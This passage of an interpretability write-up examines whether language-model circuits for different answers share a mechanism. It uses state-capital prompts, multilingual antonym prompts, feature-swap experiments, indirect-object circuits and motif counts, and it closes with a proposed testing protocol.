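This matters when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", it should output "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

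Large weights can help explain a feature, but they can also mislead. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on parts of Chinese characters, and these helped explain it. For a feature for line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but an almost equal and opposite input through attention cancelled them. Negative weights from spaces explained this feature best, because they kept it from becoming active on spaces.

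Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss, originally 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though often only slightly positive. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of them, or roughly 8 million, which is more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gives similar results to the earlier co-activation scores, and they doubt that a better score would help much. They think researchers need better units, in which most connections are unnecessary.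 The researchers studying addition could interpret it without such units because they could limit the analysis to one task and check each feature on every possible input.

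## Whether circuits for different answers share one pattern

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same feature helps to add 36 and 59 and to determine the year a volume of the journal *Polymer* was published, so those two answers share part of their mechanism. The evidence is usually less direct. A researcher may find that the graphs for "Austin" and "Sacramento" have matching groups and arrows, but still has to work out whether the model has one procedure for naming capitals or a separate one for each state.

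### Four explanations for matching graphs

| Explanation | What it means for "Austin" and "Sacramento" | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared units | The same features or neurons help promote both answers | Ablating them damages both answers in the same way |
| Exchangeable units | Texas features and California features differ, but later units use them in the same way | Replacing one set with the other gives the other capital |
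| Same shape only | Two separate chains both run from city to state to capital | The graphs match, but swaps between them fail |
| Artefact | The labels or the method create the likeness | Unrelated prompts look just as similar, or the likeness disappears under different labels |

The two circuits must be partly separate. No rule leads from "Texas" to "Austin", so the model must store each state's capital individually. But it could use the same units to detect that the question asks for a capital, and it could represent all the states in a form that the same later units can process.

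If the circuits share units or have interchangeable ones, a researcher can study two states and predict something about the other 48. If the circuits only have the same shape, the researcher has to study each state separately.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as a simple example of a two-step answer in Haiku. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features.

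The graph also contains a direct path from the "Dallas" features to "say Austin", alongside the two-step path through Texas. The model may have learned to associate the two cities directly because they often appear in the same texts.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

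On this prompt, then, Haiku represents the place separately from the kind of answer required. Swapping one state for another would be impossible without this separation, because changing the place would also change the question.

### Putting California in place of Texas

The graph for the same sentence with Oakland as the city has the same layout, with features for Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in the matching places. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of a shared pattern, because the same people labelled both graphs and had seen the first before labelling the second.

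Lindsey and colleagues therefore returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt. In symbols, they changed the activations to

$$a_i \to -k\,a_i \;\;\text{(Texas features)}, \qquad a_j \to m\,a_j^{\text{Oakland}} \;\;\text{(California features)},$$

where $k$ and $m$ set the strength. The model answered "Sacramento".

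The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and the researchers hadn't changed the features for "capital". The later parts of the circuit apparently used the California features just as they had used the Texas ones, which is good evidence that the two sets are interchangeable.

Another possible explanation is that the California features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. A researcher could check this by making the same swap in "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the circuit uses California as an input, the answer should be "Los Angeles".

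The swap also doesn't show how strong the shortcut is. The "Dallas" features still promoted "Austin" directly, but a strong enough injection of California features could outweigh them. Setting only the Texas features to zero and measuring how much of the "Austin" logit remained would give a better estimate.

Swaps with other places also worked, but they needed a stronger injection when the new place wasn't a US state. The researchers suggest that the features of such places fit less naturally into the circuit, which would make exchangeability a matter of degree. The word "state" in the prompt may also keep favouring US states. Repeating the swap in a prompt about "the country containing" a city would help separate these explanations.

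### The same steps in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for this circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of transcoder features. They wrote 50 questions of the same type and traced each one back from the sum of the top five logits. For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

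These groups match the ones in Haiku, although the model and the type of unit are different. However, the researchers knew the Haiku graph when they chose these 23 neurons, and they left out the other 234. With that many to choose from, they could probably have found a few neurons to fit several plausible diagrams. Some of the 23 fit only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

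Steering gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, and this changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

They then tested a single neuron on all 50 questions, the layer 23 neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

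This neuron is therefore shared by circuits for different answers. It helps the model give a capital rather than a state, while other neurons determine which state the question is about. The result is easier to trust than many steering results because the activation stayed fairly close to its normal range.

### "Small" and "large" in three languages

Prompts about two different cities have most of their words in common, so their circuits will overlap to some extent however the model processes them. Translations of a prompt avoid much of this problem because they share fewer words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found similar graphs for all three. Features for opposites and for small size lead to "say large" features that are active in several languages. Other features track the prompt's language, partly from the opening quotation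 mark, and select the word for "large" in that language.

The groups that the researchers considered multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one language's graph because they had too little influence there.

Comparing pruned graphs can therefore miss a lot of sharing, while counting every active feature can overstate it, because a feature can be active without contributing to the answer. The figure of 20 out of 27 is also somewhat inflated, since the researchers counted only groups they had already judged to be multilingual.

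They then exchanged three parts of the circuit separately:

| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" features replaced with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for small size replaced with features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for one language replaced with those for another | The same answer in the new language |

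The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This supports exchangeability more strongly than the California swap does. The heat features made the model write the word for "cold", not "hot", so the rest of the circuit must have applied the antonym operation to them.

The operation swap needed an unnaturally strong intervention, at six times the features' activation on the synonym prompt. It began to work at about four times that activation in all three languages, a consistency that would be surprising if their circuits were unrelated.

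Parts of the circuit differ between languages. The "say large" features often affect English words more directly, while the circuits for other languages rely more on features for saying a word in that language. In the English circuit, the features for an opening quotation mark promote the English answer mostly by inhibiting other features that would suppress it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output, even though the middle of the circuit is multilingual.

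To see whether this holds beyond antonyms, the researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs about many topics and on their translations. For each paragraph and its translation, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. They compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active on almost any text.

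In Haiku, translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end of the model. They also shared more features in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

### Overlap between 50 states

Birardi (2025) compared many more answers in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, using Gemma-2 2B and cross-layer transcoder features. To group and label features for the state-capitals question, Birardi used probe prompts, including one that names the state and one that names its capital.

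For two sets of features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Across all 1,225 pairs of states, the average overlap was 0.543 in early layers, 0.440 in middle layers and 0.293 in late layers. In questions about the founders of companies, it fell from 0.496 in early layers to 0.164 in late ones.

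Early features are therefore often part of the circuits for several answers, while late ones, including many "say X" features, are more specific. The early overlap may partly reflect the prompts' wording, which is mostly shared, because early features mostly respond to particular words. The overlap in late layers is better evidence of how the model produces its answers.

Birardi's other measure makes the difference look larger. Features that had the same label in two states' graphs carried 74.6% of the influence in early layers but only 16.3% in late layers. Unlike the overlap, this measure depends on the labels, which can make a single feature look like two different ones.

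The Dallas and Oakland graphs had 148 features in common, 29 of which had different labels. Fifteen of those 29 were labeled "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph.

The naming rule probably explains this. When a feature is most active on a function word such as "is", the method names it after a nearby content word, usually the next one. A feature that promotes capitals in general would therefore be called "Say (Austin)" on one prompt and "Say (Sacramento)" on the other. A researcher comparing only the labels would see two features with matching roles, although the model uses one feature for both answers.

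The group that *ADAG* labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" in Qwen3 32B is a similar case, because the model needed it to answer "Austin". (Dallas and Oakland are not a typical pair. Their graphs are more alike than those of about 93% of state pairs.)

The labels still contain useful information. Birardi tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about each of the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the automatically labelled features, and for 38 with 22 features that a person had chosen and grouped. When Birardi shuffled the group labels of those 22 features, the method amplified the wrong ones and never worked.

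### Thousands of swaps

Birardi also tried all 2,450 swaps from one state to another. Each swap inhibited features from the original state's graph, amplified features from the new state's graph, and left attention free to change. A swap counted as a success if the new capital appeared within the next ten tokens.

The success rate was 72.8%, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. The paper also gives a rate of 4.6% for random features at a single fixed strength, which is hard to reconcile with the lower 0.7% after a search over strengths, but both are far below 72.8%. Selecting features by their influence alone, up to the same total influence, succeeded in 4.2% of cases.

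However, 72.8% overestimates how exchangeable the states are, because it uses the best combination of feature groups and strengths for each pair. Many of the successful swaps also amplified features for the new capital, and inserting "say Sacramento" features could produce "Sacramento" without the rest of the circuit.

Swapping only the middle step, such as Texas for California, is a better test. The table gives the success rates at one fixed strength.

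| Question | Swaps | Middle step only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

Swapping the middle step worked for most questions about books and roughly a quarter of those about states, but rarely for those about companies or paintings. These failures don't prove that the model has separate mechanisms. The graphs for paintings had an unusually high rate of error nodes, so the swaps may have missed important parts of the circuit. The fixed swap strength was also too high for many pairs.

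The results for books also show that units can be exchangeable even when their circuits have relatively little in common. On average, the graphs for two books shared fewer features than the graphs for two states (an overlap of 0.308 against 0.465), but swapping the middle step worked much more often for books.

In one failed case, Birardi inserted Kansas features into a prompt about Vermont, and the model named Hutchinson, a Kansas city, instead of the state's capital, Topeka. Birardi suspects that the features represent Kansas cities in general.

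The loss of the original answer is much weaker evidence than the appearance of the predicted new one, because almost any large disturbance can stop a model from outputting "Austin". Swaps using all the labelled features removed the original capital 92.8% of the time, but swaps using random features also removed it 83.4% of the time.

### The same head, used for different reasons

Circuits can also vary when the task stays the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* compares circuits for many versions of the indirect-object task by tracing the signals that affect each head's attention. A signal here is the part of an earlier component's output that affects a head's attention along one direction.

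In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which depended on the wording of the prompt.

Both of GPT-2's clusters used head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, but the combined signals that set its query pointed in partly opposite directions in the two clusters. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover's query matched that mark. When the answer came first in the pair, this cue couldn't work, so the head relied on more general signs of parallel structure.

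The model uses the same head to copy the name in both formats, but it selects the name to copy in different ways. A list of heads would have missed this difference and suggested that the two formats share a mechanism. A unit should count as fully shared only if the causes of its activity match, as well as its effect on the output.

The researchers found something similar in mGPT, a multilingual model. When they gave it the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, its circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The model reused many components across languages, but often with language-specific signals. Circuits were more similar between languages with closer syntax (correlation 0.83) or ancestry (0.88), though there were only six pairs of languages.

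This is less sharing than Haiku showed on the antonym prompts. The models and methods differ, so the results are hard to compare directly. The task may matter too, since finding the right name depends on sentence structure, which varies between languages more than the meaning of "small" does.

The same work traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. Near the end, an MLP makes a head in layer 18 look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and carries "Austin" to the last position. Texas doesn't appear among the main steps, but a Texas step could have happened inside the MLPs at the "Dallas" position, because the method doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal.

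### Do feedforward loops show a common pattern?

Researchers can also compare the shapes of graphs without labelling any features. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates Texas, Texas activates "say Austin", and "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin". This is a feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. Biologists look for such recurring patterns, called motifs, in networks of genes.

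In a motif count on 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, every graph had more feedforward loops than its randomly rewired copies. On average, the number was 25.7 standard deviations above the mean for the copies.

The important question is whether this is more than a layered graph would produce by chance. If edges only run forward, any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop. With $n$ nodes in order, and a probability $p$ that any earlier node connects to any later one, the expected number is

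$$\binom{n}{3}\, p^3.$$

One of the 99 graphs, which traces a refusal to explain how to make a bomb, has 69 nodes and 876 edges, about 37% of the possible forward edges. If those edges were placed at random, the formula gives about 2,700 feedforward loops. If the edges could also point in either direction, the expected number would be about 2,050, because a quarter of the triangles would be cycles instead. A researcher who ignored the order of the layers would mistake this difference for a preference for feedforward loops.

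The rewired copies were meant to keep every edge pointing forward, and a graph with only forward edges can't have cycles or two-way connections. But the copies reportedly had more of both than the real graphs, so at least some copies must have had edges that didn't point forward. The reported excess of loops therefore doesn't show whether they are more common than layering alone would explain.

Even a real excess of loops could come from amplification rather than reasoning. Amplification produces near-duplicate features in successive layers, and if the first feeds the second and both feed the third, the three form a loop. In a graph for the Dallas question, the strongest loop connected the word "state" to two features in the first few layers.

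A better baseline would first combine near-duplicate features, then rewire edges only between the same two layers and token positions. Even if some motifs were still more common than in that baseline, this wouldn't show that two answers share a mechanism. The motif profiles were similar for every kind of task, from arithmetic to refusals, so they can't be used to distinguish a pair of answers such as Austin and Sacramento from an unrelated pair.

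### How to test for a shared mechanism

To test whether a model has a common mechanism for state capitals, a researcher could take these steps:

1. **Write matched prompts.** Use the same sentence for cities in several states, then repeat the set with a different wording in case the circuit depends on the format. Choose capitals that begin with different tokens. Keep one state, such as Georgia, out of the analysis.
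2. **Make a separate graph for each answer.** Use the same type of target and the same pruning settings. Give the features to the person labelling them in random order, without saying which prompt each came from.
3. **Measure the overlap in each layer.** Do this for all active features and again for the pruned graphs. Compare it with the overlap between unrelated prompts, including some with a similar frame, such as "Fact: the author of the book containing Ishmael is".
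4. **Ablate the features the answers have in common.** If a feature promotes capitals in general, removing it should make "Austin" and "Sacramento" both lose ground to answers that aren't capitals.
5. **Swap the features that differ, in both directions.** Put California into the Dallas prompt and Texas into the Oakland prompt, changing only the middle step at first. Use random features of equal combined strength as a control, and leave attention free to change.
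6. **Predict the answer that was kept out.** Fix the rules for choosing features, layers and strengths before looking at Georgia. Then use those rules to find the Georgia features on a prompt about Savannah and insert them into the Dallas prompt. The model should answer "Atlanta".

Testing swaps in both directions helps because one direction can succeed too easily. In the paintings experiment, the only successful swap of both the painter and the first name had "Claude" as its target, which was the model's third-ranked token before the intervention.

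The researcher also needs to check that the swap method can work. To do this, the researcher can inhibit the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and insert Texas features from a prompt about Houston. If this fails to restore "Austin", the chosen features probably leave out too much of the circuit, and a failed California swap would be only weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

If that check succeeds, the following results would count against sharing:

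- The overlap in middle and late layers is no higher than for the prompt about Ishmael. Any common features then probably reflect the wording rather than a procedure for finding capitals.
- Ablating the common features removes "Austin" but has little effect on "Sacramento". The features are active on both prompts, but only one answer depends on them.
- The California features produce "Sacramento" even when the prompt asks for the state's largest city. They promote that word directly and do not serve as an input to a common procedure.
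- Swaps work for the states used to choose the settings but fail for Georgia. The researcher has then fitted the method to a few examples and has not found a general pattern.
- Swaps fail in both directions across a range of strengths, and ablation finds no unit that both answers need. The two circuits then have at most their shape in common.
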